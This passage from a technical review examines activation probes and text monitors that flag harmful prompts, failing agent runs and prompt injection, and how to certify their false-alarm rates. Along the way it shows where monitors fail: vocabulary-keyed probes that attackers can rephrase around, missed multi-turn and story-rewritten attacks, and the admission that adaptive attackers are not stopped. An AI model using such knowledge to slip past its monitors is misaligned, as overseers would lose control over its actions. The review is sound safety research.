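| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

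The probe in the first row was trained on nearly the same kind of data as the strategic-deception probes. It scores slightly below chance once the instructions no longer differ. Scores for the probes in the fourth and fifth rows hardly change, which makes sense because the instructions in their training data didn't reveal the label. But these two probes fail the formatting test, so they seem to track whether the model is obeying instructions.

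The last row shows results for von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. They trained it on examples where the true answer disobeys an order, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising. Its result on the personas is better evidence because those were not in its training data.

The drop in the third column has possible causes besides the missing cue. After a persona instruction, the true answer is also less likely and disobedient, and either change could lower the score. The researchers also had to insert the true answers, since a model playing a flat-earther would rarely write them, which arguably makes the second column closer to real use. But a company's chatbot often has the same opening instruction for every user, and a probe that relies on differences between instructions can't tell honest answers from false ones in that case.

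Single words can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Intent* examines probes that detect malicious requests to agents. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far below chance, so the probes usually ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones, perhaps because the remaining words were associated with the wrong label. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that seemed to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. These probes responded mostly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and didn't generalise to free-form prompts.

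A probe that reacts to vocabulary may still catch attackers who use that vocabulary. But if it is used as a gate, it could also interrupt people who use the same words for harmless reasons, and attackers can rephrase. A useful control is to test whether a language model does as well when given the same text without the activations. Bauer and colleagues made this comparison when asking why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. Their starting oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 for correctness with activations from the last 50 tokens, which beat a model that read the full text, but it averaged 1.26 with only the last token's activation.

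### Hard tasks and failing runs

A probe that predicts whether an agent will fail can get a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores what happens in each run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90.

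The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the tasks are reversed, and the predictor ranks it incorrectly. The other 18 pairs compare two runs of the same task, which have equal scores and count half, so the predictor is at chance within a task. The total is 81 + 9, or 90 out of 100.

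In general, the AUROC over all runs is a weighted average:

A_pool = w·A_within + (1 − w)·A_cross

Here w is the share of pairs that compare a failed and a successful run of the same task by the same agent. A_within is the AUROC for those pairs, and A_cross is the AUROC for the rest. In the example, w is 0.18, A_within is 0.5 and A_cross is 81/82, or about 0.99.

With more tasks, w becomes tiny. It was about 0.07% in a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each. Raising A_within from chance to perfect would then add only about 0.0003 to A_pool if A_cross stayed the same. A_pool is therefore almost useless for judging how well a monitor separates failing runs from successful ones on the same task.

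Real benchmarks show the same gap. On about 80,000 runs of a coding agent, a predictor given only the agent's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 and a within-task AUROC of 0.543. After 20 turns, these rose to 0.746 and 0.653, so some information about the particular run appears later.

That predictor used features of the agent's visible behaviour. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of two open models after one, three, five and ten turns. The probes' mean within-task AUROCs were 0.513 and 0.509 for the two models. The activations did contain information about the task, since a probe could identify the code repository with an AUROC of up to 1.00. For the first model, the study could detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554, so it may have missed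 a weaker signal.

Runs by weaker agents were easier to predict. Across 17 models on another benchmark, within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in many other ways, but the trend suggests that a monitor developed on a small model may not work on a stronger one.

The timing of a prediction can also leak information about the outcome. Some studies score a run a quarter of the way through, a point that can't be located until the run has ended. One published monitor reached an AUROC of 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn after a similar amount of activity. The run's final length alone, which isn't available during the run, gave an AUROC of 0.614.

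Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then replayed recorded runs to test how useful the two kinds of information are under a fixed token budget. At each step, a policy chose a task and drew one of its recorded attempts at random, and the tokens used in that attempt were deducted from the budget. The score was the number of different tasks solved before the tokens ran out. One policy favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token, with initial estimates based on another model's success rates. Another tried every task but aborted runs that a monitor flagged after five turns. This monitor modelled the agent's recorded actions and used no activations.

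On 250 held-out tasks, a policy that only aborted runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than one that chose tasks well, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy reduced the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, though none of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The monitor produced no measurable gain even though the replay favoured it by counting only the tokens an aborted run had used before it stopped.

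In simulations of better monitors, early aborting started to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and 0.93 with 5 million. The real early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. On a second benchmark, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens.

These thresholds apply to aborting, where the only benefit of a correct alarm is the tokens it saves. An intervention that could rescue a failing run might be worthwhile even with a weaker monitor. Recognising a hard task helps with some decisions, such as whether to send it to a stronger model before the agent starts, but not with deciding which of two attempts at that task to interrupt.

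### The knowing-saying study

A probe can also detect an error almost perfectly without predicting whether the error will matter. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, where each step uses the previous answer. They made copies with one wrong intermediate answer, for example by using 3 + 3 where the problem needed 3 × 3, and carried the mistake through the later steps. Each copy is paired with its correct version, so a probe can't score well just by recognising hard problems.

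The researchers trained probes on four small open models, running one of them both with and without extended reasoning. Each probe separated clean contexts from corrupted ones with an AUROC above 0.98, and the best reached 0.997. The result held up in two good checks. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the training split changed AUROC by at most 0.003. When the researchers left one of the five kinds of error out of training, the probes still detected it with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model.

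Goel and colleagues then took only the runs with an inserted error and tested whether the same probe could predict which errors would lead to a wrong final answer. Its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. The probe's score was high whenever an error was present, whether or not the model reached the right answer. The researchers had expected beforehand that a high score sustained over several steps would be a better sign of failure than a single high peak, but neither measure predicted failure.

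The failure-prediction result is less precise than the detection result. The models solved only about 13 to 31% of the clean problems, so an inserted error could turn at most that share of the answers from right to wrong. A run also counts as a failure only if it ends wrong with the error and right without it, so the comparison group includes problems the model would have got wrong anyway. The figures show that the probe can't identify which answers an error made wrong, but they don't directly measure how well it predicts wrong answers in general.

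Measures based on the model's token probabilities detected the errors with AUROCs of at most 0.694, and the models without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their answers. Extended reasoning cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with an error from 27.9% to 1.2%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.99, so it did not reflect how often the model got past the errors.

Unlike most studies of this kind, this one also acted on the alarms. The researchers tried three interventions, each at most three times per run:

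- Reprompting adds an instruction to check the previous work.
- Replacing the prior step generates the previous answer again and continues from the new one.
- Branch-and-pick generates four candidates for the next step and keeps the one with the lowest error score from the probe.

On Llama-3.1-8B, branch-and-pick rescued four wrong answers and broke no correct ones. A result this small could easily be luck, since a four-to-nothing split in either direction would happen one time in eight if rescues and breakages were equally likely. On Qwen2.5-3B, reprompting neither rescued nor broke any answers. The table shows how many answers the other two interventions rescued and broke on that model.

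| Inserted error | Runs | Replace the prior step | Branch-and-pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 16 | 7 rescued, 1 broken | 0 rescued, 0 broken |
| Off by one | 13 | 4 rescued, 5 broken | 2 rescued, 0 broken |
| Ten times too large | 9 | 3 rescued, 2 broken | 1 rescued, 0 broken |
| Wrong operation | 16 | 5 rescued, 4 broken | 1 rescued, 0 broken |
| Wrong percentage base | 11 | 2 rescued, 4 broken | 0 rescued, 1 broken |
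| Total | 65 | 21 rescued, 16 broken | 4 rescued, 1 broken |

Replacing the prior step rescues 21 wrong answers and breaks 16 correct ones, for a net gain of five. Branch-and-pick rescues four and breaks one, for a net gain of three, but Goel and colleagues prefer it because it breaks so few answers. If rescuing a wrong answer has value L and breaking a correct one does harm c, replacement is better when 21L − 16c is greater than 4L − c, which means c must be less than about 1.13L. Replacement also needs less computation, since branch-and-pick increases the computation needed to run the model roughly tenfold.

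The two interventions also did best on different errors. Replacing the prior step worked well for wrong units but did net harm for wrong percentage bases. The researchers suggest choosing the intervention by error type, but that would require a classifier for error types, which they don't have. The table also has only 9 to 16 runs of each type.

All 65 runs contained an inserted error, so the trial doesn't show what false alarms would do to clean runs. The probe fired on 96 to 100% of runs with errors, so the results are close to what the same interventions would have achieved if the researchers had applied them to every run.

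### From held-out scores to interventions

Held-out scoring can rule out some gates without anyone having to run them. Suppose a probe's scores have the same distribution in runs that will fail and runs that will succeed. AUROC is then 0.5, and t equals f at every threshold, so the net-value formula becomes

net value = t·[π·r·L − (1 − π)·d·c]

The expression in brackets does not depend on the probe. The best policy is to intervene every time if the expression is positive and never to intervene if it is negative. The probe helps only if its score happens to pick out cases where the intervention works unusually well.

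A held-out detection rate also limits how much a gate can help. Even if every repair works and the gate spoils no answers, it gains only π·t·L per conversation. A probe that detects 60 of 100 harmful conversations can prevent at most 60 harms, and a developer can drop it if that isn't enough to justify the cost of running it. This limit holds only if the held-out examples resemble the traffic the gate will receive.

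Even a perfect AUROC does not determine r and d, the effects of intervening. If a gate is meant to prevent wrong answers, the label should be whether the final answer will be wrong, not whether the run contains an error. In the Qwen trial, all 16 answers that replacement changed from right to wrong came from runs that contained an error. A held-out test that labels errors would count an alarm on any of these runs as a correct detection, even though leaving them alone would have been better.

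Even with the right label, held-out examples come from runs where nobody intervened. Once a gate acts, the probe scores activations that the intervention has changed, and its old error rates may no longer apply. When Goel and colleagues replaced the prior step, the share of runs that set off the probe fell from nearly all to between 32 and 39%, without a comparable rise in correct answers. A developer who judged the intervention by the probe's score would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

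## Testing alarms at a fixed false-alarm limit

A gate acts at one threshold, so an operator needs to know how the probe performs there. A fixed-limit test starts from the share of harmless tasks that the operator is willing to interrupt, such as 5%. Researchers use one set of labelled examples to find a threshold that should keep false alarms below that limit. They then fix the threshold and measure the detection and false-alarm rates once, on new examples.

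If evaluators chose the threshold on the test examples instead, they could always get a 5% false-alarm rate there, but that rate would not predict the rate on new traffic. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out a strict procedure for avoiding this with activation monitors. It fixes the layer, the features and the success criteria in advance, keeps all versions of a task on the same side of the split, and stores a digital fingerprint of the thresholds before anyone opens the test data. If a run crashes during the test, nobody replaces it.

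### How many harmless cases a limit needs

Suppose researchers score m independent harmless cases and put the threshold at the highest score, so that only a higher score raises an alarm. Let s be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The threshold breaks the 5% limit only if it lies below s, which happens only if all m cases scored below s. Each case does so with probability 0.95, so the chance of ending up with a bad threshold is

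0.95^m

This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59. Certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence therefore takes at least 59 harmless cases. For a limit α and an acceptable chance δ of a bad threshold, the minimum is

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Certifying a 10% limit at 95% confidence requires 29 cases, and a 1% limit requires 299. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives an example from factory inspection, where 150 images of normal products are too few to certify a 1% limit at that confidence. By the formula, 150 images would give a confidence of about 78%.

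The threshold can be lower when there are more harmless cases. For a 5% limit, Gao has to use the highest score with 69 cases, but can use the second-highest with 100 and the twelfth-highest with 372. On average, a new harmless case exceeds the highest of 69 scores only one time in 70, or 1.4%. With so few cases, the monitor's false-alarm rate is well below the limit, and it misses cases that it could have caught with a lower threshold.

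The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one case. The calculation covers only harmless cases, and measuring the detection rate requires harmful ones, which are usually much harder to collect.

### One task, many checks

An agent may take dozens of steps, and a monitor that scores every step can raise a false alarm at each one. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40.1% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of setting off at least one false alarm.

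| Independent checks per task | Harmless tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Real checks are rarely independent, because successive steps share most of their context. With ten checks that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the rate per task could be anywhere from 5%, if all the checks always agree, to 50%, if no two false alarms ever fall in the same task. More data on single checks wouldn't narrow this range. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a safety monitor for robots, sets a limit of 10% per step. It also reports the measured trigger rates, because correlated steps rule out a clean guarantee for a whole run.

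The solution is to treat each task as one case. Researchers record the highest score in each harmless task and set the threshold from these maxima. A task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score is above the threshold, so dependence between checks within a task no longer matters. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) applies this method to probes on the internal states of robot-control models.

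The difference matters because f in the net-value formula is the false-alarm rate per conversation. In the earlier example of a million conversations, Probe A had a false-alarm rate of 5% per conversation and spoiled about 5,000 answers. If the rate had been 5% per check, and each conversation had ten independent checks and at most one spoiled answer, Probe A would have spoiled about 40,000 answers.

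### Four tests of activation monitors

Gao applied the procedure to four prediction tasks, with limits of 5% and 10%:

- High stakes: recognising conversations with potentially serious consequences, as McKenzie and colleagues' probes do.
- Refusal: predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes the first word of its answer.
- AgentDojo: predicting whether an agent will carry out instructions that an attacker has planted in the output of one of its tools. The monitor reads the agent, a Qwen2.5-7B model, just after it receives them.
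- ST-WebAgentBench: predicting whether an agent that uses business software through a web browser will fail its task.

In each test, Gao compared a monitor based on visible text, one based on activations, and a joint monitor that combines the two. The table shows the main results, including those for activation-only monitors on AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench.

| Test and monitor | AUROC | Detected at 5% limit | False alarms | Detected at 10% limit | False alarms |
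|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, joint | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusal, joint | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| AgentDojo, last token's activation | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, last token's activation | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

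At the 5% false-alarm limit, the joint monitors for high stakes and refusals miss 36% and 28% of the cases they should catch, respectively, although their AUROC scores look excellent. Gao required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits, and no monitor reached it.

The mean-activation monitor on AgentDojo had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% false-alarm limit. For example, if every positive case scored above 92% of the negative cases and below the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but no threshold with a false-alarm rate under 8% would detect any positive cases.

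Two features of the test widened the gap. First, Gao calculated this AUROC over single attempts but counted false alarms by case. Gao ran each case ten times and counted an alarm on any harmless attempt as a false alarm for the case, which raises the threshold. Second, the monitor raised no false alarms at either limit, so its thresholds were stricter than the test data required.

This monitor was part of a secondary analysis. The two primary activation-based monitors read only the last token's activation, and they caught one or two of the 38 cases at the 5% limit. At the 10% limit they caught 20 and 22, but their false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%, about twice the limit.

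Grouping ten attempts into one case suits a system that retries its tasks, but the results depend heavily on the grouping. When Gao repeated the analysis on each of the ten attempts separately, with new thresholds, the joint monitor's detection rate at the 10% limit ranged from 0 to 96%. Each of these analyses has few positive cases, so much of the spread is probably noise.

In the first two tests, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% for high stakes and from 61% to 72% for refusals. The text monitor for high stakes used simple word features, so a better text classifier might close some of that gap. An ideal classifier could do at least as well as any probe given the same text, because the model computes its activations from that text. On AgentDojo, the joint monitor caught no more cases than the text monitor at either limit.

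### Too few cases, overlapping scores and shifting data

The web-agent test had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. Gao's procedure therefore sets no threshold, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Reporting this as a false-alarm rate of zero would be misleading, because a monitor that is switched off has the same rate. With enough harmless cases, the procedure could set a threshold, but the monitor might still detect very little.

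The refusal test had plenty of harmless cases (372), but the monitor misses refusals at the 5% limit because some requests the model goes on to refuse get the same scores as requests it answers. Even when Gao dropped certification and set the threshold at the top 5% of harmless scores, the activation monitor detected only 74.8% of refusals. More data for setting the threshold can't separate overlapping scores, so this monitor needs a better probe.

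The high-stakes test is less clear-cut because its threshold came from 69 cases, so the actual false-alarm rate was 0.7% when the limit was 5%. At the 10% limit, the joint monitor had an actual false-alarm rate of 2.3% and detected 74.2% of the test cases. Lowering the threshold further can only add detections, so the monitor would have detected at least that share at an actual rate of 5%. The small data set therefore partly explains the headline detection rate of 64%.

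One way to reduce overlap at the false-alarm rates where the gate will operate is to train the probe for those rates. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor with partial AUROC as its objective, counting only false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer who chose by AUROC would have picked the worse gate. The experiment shows that AUROC and detection at a limit can move in opposite directions, but it isn't good evidence for this training method, because Gao had already seen the test results and a version trained for the 5% limit cut detection there from 71.9% to 57.4%.

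On AgentDojo, the thresholds for a 10% false-alarm limit failed because the test data differed from the data used to set them. The threshold for the last-token activation monitor was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, so about 5% of new harmless cases should exceed it. In the test, 14 of 75 (19%) did. If both sets came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more would be 0.17%. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was also too high, at 20%, so the cause is probably a difference between the tasks in the two sets rather than something specific to activations.

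The text monitor's false-alarm rate also varied by setting. At the 5% limit, it was 2.7% on AgentDojo's harmless cases overall but 14.3% on those set in the messaging app Slack.

False-alarm rates can shift even more when real people start using a system. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm limit on 200 instructions from Dolly, a curated data set, and then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One of their detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmless and malicious prompts. Its false-alarm rate on the real users' prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model, and a linear probe on Llama-2 had a rate of 19.8%.

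Such a shift can make detection look better than it is. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve types, but it also flagged 23.6% of harmless real prompts. Setting thresholds on real traffic controlled false alarms better and revealed types of attack that the detectors mostly missed, some despite a high AUROC. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing a detector's reference examples to catch one type of attack could make it miss more of another.

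### How far the audit goes

Gao is the audit's only author, and its test groups are small. Catching 0 of 38 cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, and raising 14 false alarms among 75 cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate between 11% and 29%. Gao had planned for at least 40 positive AgentDojo cases but fell short of that number, and so labels that test as having insufficient support.

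The AgentDojo and web-agent tests followed plans fixed in advance, but both examined only one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. The other two tests reused benchmarks whose earlier results Gao had already seen. In the refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set. Leaving those out made little difference, and the joint monitor still detected 71% at the 5% false-alarm limit. The audit shows that these failures happen, but not how common they are, because it covers only four hand-picked tasks.

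The audit also doesn't account for how much harm and good interventions do, which makes the 80% detection requirement hard to justify. A gate with 64% detection and a full 5% of false alarms falls well short of Gao's requirement but could still do more good than harm. Under the earlier assumptions about steering, and with one harm as bad as 100 spoiled answers, it would do so if more than about one conversation in 10,000 was harmful.

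### Conformal risk control

Certification makes it unlikely that the chosen threshold breaks the limit. Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee but needs fewer cases. Given n harmless cases, it chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where k is the number of those cases that would raise an alarm. With 99 cases and a 5% limit, k can be 4, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. If a new harmless case comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it is among the top five, which has a probability of 5%. *CORA* (2026) uses the same argument to limit harmful actions by an agent that operates a mobile phone.

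The argument assumes that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption fails when traffic changes, as it did between Dolly and the real users, and no formula applied to the old data can correct for that.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that researchers might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set can have a true false-alarm rate above 5%. In this example, the chance of that is 44%. Gao's certification keeps that chance below 5%, but it requires a stricter threshold, which with 100 cases is the second-highest score. For a 5% limit, conformal risk control needs at least 19 harmless cases, and certification needs at least 59.

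An overall false-alarm limit also doesn't hold within every group of cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which limits the influence of untrusted data on agents' tool calls, sets a separate limit for each role that data can play in a call. A role with n examples can't have a limit below 1/(n + 1), so the method has to pool rare roles with others or block them. An operator who wanted a separate 5% limit for Slack tasks would need at least 19 harmless Slack cases.

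*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of guarantee on answers to mathematical problems and on harmful conversations. Most of its monitors rely on a separate model that reads the text, and some use the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its own words. None of them use activations. False alarms stayed within the limits on held-out data from the same sources, where exchangeability is a safe assumption.

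Detection depended almost entirely on the score. For a small Mistral model and a 30% false-alarm limit, monitors based on a separate verifier caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while those based on word probabilities caught about half, even though both had the same guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues also show how to limit missed detections instead, but then the number of false alarms depends on the quality of the score.

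The same method can limit how often an intervention disturbs a safe answer. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, steer a model by restricting its choice of words without altering its activations. A classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be safe, and a filter removes every next token that would take this probability below a threshold c. If the estimates were exact and a prompt had a probability p of getting a safe answer, the filter would disturb at most this share of its safe answers:

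[c/(1 − c)] · [(1 − p)/p]

For p = 95% and c = 20%, the limit is 1.3%. A real classifier's mistakes can invalidate the formula, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c using conformal risk control on a sample of safe answers.

### Sequential tests as bets

The formula for exact estimates comes from a family of tests that model monitoring as a series of bets that a run will fail. The odds would be fair if the run were going to succeed, so large winnings are evidence of failure.

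Suppose a monitor gives each step a high or a low score. Low scores occur at 60% of steps in failing runs and 20% in successful ones, regardless of earlier steps. The stake starts at 1. A low score multiplies it by 60/20, or 3, and a high score multiplies it by 40/80, or 0.5. In a successful run the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average.

By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α in a successful run is at most α. For a 5% limit, the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. Three low scores in a row would take it to 27. The limit covers the whole run, however long, so false alarms don't compound as they do with a separate test at each step.

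The theorem requires the exact odds, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) estimates them from past runs of agents and reasoning models, using scores from verifiers that read text. The theorem's guarantee doesn't hold for estimated odds, so *E-valuator* doesn't rely on 1/α as the threshold. It records the highest stake in each of a separate set of successful runs and certifies a threshold on those maxima, which takes the same minimum number of cases as Gao's method. The new guarantee assumes that the runs are independent and that future successful runs come from the same distribution.

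On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues compared methods with a limit of 40% on false alarms, the share of successful runs flagged. Their method flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Certifying a threshold on the verifier's raw scores held false alarms to 12% but flagged only 36% of failing runs. A simpler rule, which stopped a run whenever the verifier's estimated chance of success fell below 40%, exceeded the limit by flagging 60% of successful runs. Recalibrating the verifier's probabilities didn't reliably keep false alarms within the limit either, because a calibrated probability of success at one step doesn't determine how often a successful run will dip below a given value.

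Betting monitors don't always outperform a plain threshold. In Schirmer and colleagues' mathematical tests, they caught about as many wrong solutions as a plain threshold did, or somewhat more, but much later. The plain threshold flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average. The betting version that relied on Ville's inequality with estimated odds also exceeded the 5% and 10% false-alarm limits on the Mistral model.

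### Limited false alarms and useful interventions

These guarantees all limit f, the false-alarm rate in the net-value formula. They don't constrain the repair probability r or the damage d, and limiting f alone doesn't ensure that a monitor detects anything. A monitor that raised an alarm on a random 5% of tasks would satisfy a 5% limit.

When alarms trigger interventions, a threshold set to meet the false-alarm limit on runs without interventions still applies to the first alarm in each run, because that alarm depends only on what happened before any intervention. The threshold doesn't apply to later alarms in the same run, which come after an intervention.

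Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, with exact probabilities, their filter never lowers a prompt's chance of getting a safe answer. The proof doesn't extend to a classifier that makes mistakes, and it doesn't cover whether the filtered answer is as helpful as the unfiltered one.

In other cases the intervention itself has an obvious downside. Sadhuka and colleagues used their alarms to stop runs early on a set of mathematical problems, which saved 16% of the tokens but reduced the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%.

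*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for a coding agent. Its monitor bets on visible events such as tool errors and repeated actions, and uses no activations. The proof of its error limits assumes that successful runs are exchangeable with one another, that failing runs are too, and that the learned rules would perform similarly if a few training runs changed. The limit on false interventions is looser than the 1% used for the betting threshold, because the method also lets the monitor fire unusually often on a tenth of the successful training runs.

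On 120 test tasks, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 18.3% across all runs to 21.6% among the remaining ones, but the agent solved 19 tasks instead of 22. The agent also used 34% fewer tokens, or about 24% fewer per solved task. The monitor is therefore useful when the token budget is too small to run every task, but harmful when the goal is to solve as many of these 120 tasks as possible.

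## How production monitors weight missed harms and false alarms

Gao's audit gives every false alarm on a harmless task the same weight. A company that monitors real traffic has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to stop one attack, and whether interrupting a security researcher is as bad as interrupting someone who wants help with a spreadsheet. Google DeepMind's researchers express these decisions as a weighted sum of error rates. Anthropic's researchers fix the share of ordinary traffic that a system may refuse, then look for the design that stops the most attacks.

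### The weights for the Gemini probes

The probes that Kramár and colleagues built look for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. To set a threshold, the researchers choose the value with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They use three weights:

- 50 for the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, such as chat and coding requests.
- 5 for the miss rate, which is the share of attacks that raise no alarm.
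- 2 for the false-alarm rate on hard benign cases, which resemble attacks. One example asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software.

They use the same weights to compare finished classifiers. The published test results fit the formula

weighted error = (50·F_ordinary + 5·M + 2·F_hard) / 57

where each term is the plain average over the test sets of that kind. For example, when the researchers prompted the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as the classifier, the three averages were 0.5%, 11.5% and 16.9%, which gives 2.04%.

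These weights make one percentage point of false alarms count ten times as much as one point of misses. But harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, so a single miss counts much more than a single false alarm. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. In 10 million prompts, one extra point of false alarms is about 100,000 interrupted users, and one extra point of misses is 10 attacks, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, one miss would count as much as about 100. The paper doesn't say how common attacks are, so readers can't tell how many false alarms the researchers considered as bad as one miss.

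Kramár and colleagues justify the weights by saying that attacks are rare (they write "true negatives" for attacks, which must be a slip) and that they want to almost never flag ordinary prompts. They first gave misses a weight of 1, which reduced false alarms but led to extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5.

The weight of 2 also depends on how common hard benign prompts are. If they made up about 4% of harmless traffic, every false alarm would count equally under the weights of 50 and 2. If they were rarer, interrupting a security researcher would count for more than interrupting an ordinary user. The weight of 2 affects only the final comparison, because the validation data contain no hard benign cases.

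The formula also gives a score for having no monitor. A monitor that never raises an alarm misses every attack, so its weighted error is 500/57, or 8.8%. The running-average probe that flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts scores 8.6%, which is barely better than no monitor. Two other probes score 21.9% and 38.1%, so by these weights they are worse than no monitor.

### Long prompts and unfamiliar attacks

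All the test sets differ from the data that the researchers used for training and setting thresholds. Even the ordinary prompts differ, since those in the test set are all coding requests and the validation set has none. The long test prompts contain whole code repositories. The harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and the harmful ones have an attack inserted at the start, at the end or before the last repository.

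| Test set | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary, long | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: hard benign, short | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: hard benign, several turns | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Misses: short attacks | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses: long attacks | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
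| Misses: attacks over several turns | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses: attacks rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token and averages over the whole prompt. In a long prompt, the harmless tokens can outweigh the attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average. This change cut misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long prompts in the training data. An attention probe trained on long prompts missed 1.3%, but training it was 22 times as expensive.

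The new design did little to improve detection of attacks rewritten as stories. The selected probe still missed a quarter of attacks that build up over several turns, perhaps partly because the training data contained only 41 such attacks. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Pairing the probe with a language model

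Flash, prompted as a classifier, has a lower weighted error than the selected probe but costs over 10,000 times as much. The two-threshold cascade sends Flash only the prompts on which the probe is uncertain. To find the thresholds, the researchers start by sending every prompt to Flash. They then move prompts to the probe from both ends of its score range, each time choosing the end where saving a call to Flash adds the least weighted error.

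Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash produced the lowest error, although an appendix lists about 3% for what seems to be the same setting. Sending more increased the error because Flash misclassified some prompts that the probe had classified correctly. A cascade could achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Replacing Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no advantage at any cost level.

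The size of the gain is uncertain. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers chose the best setting using the test results, which favours the cascade.

Some budgets would require choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. An attacker could exploit that by resending a prompt until the choice favored them. The setting with the lowest error never needs a random choice.

### Anthropic's limit on refusals

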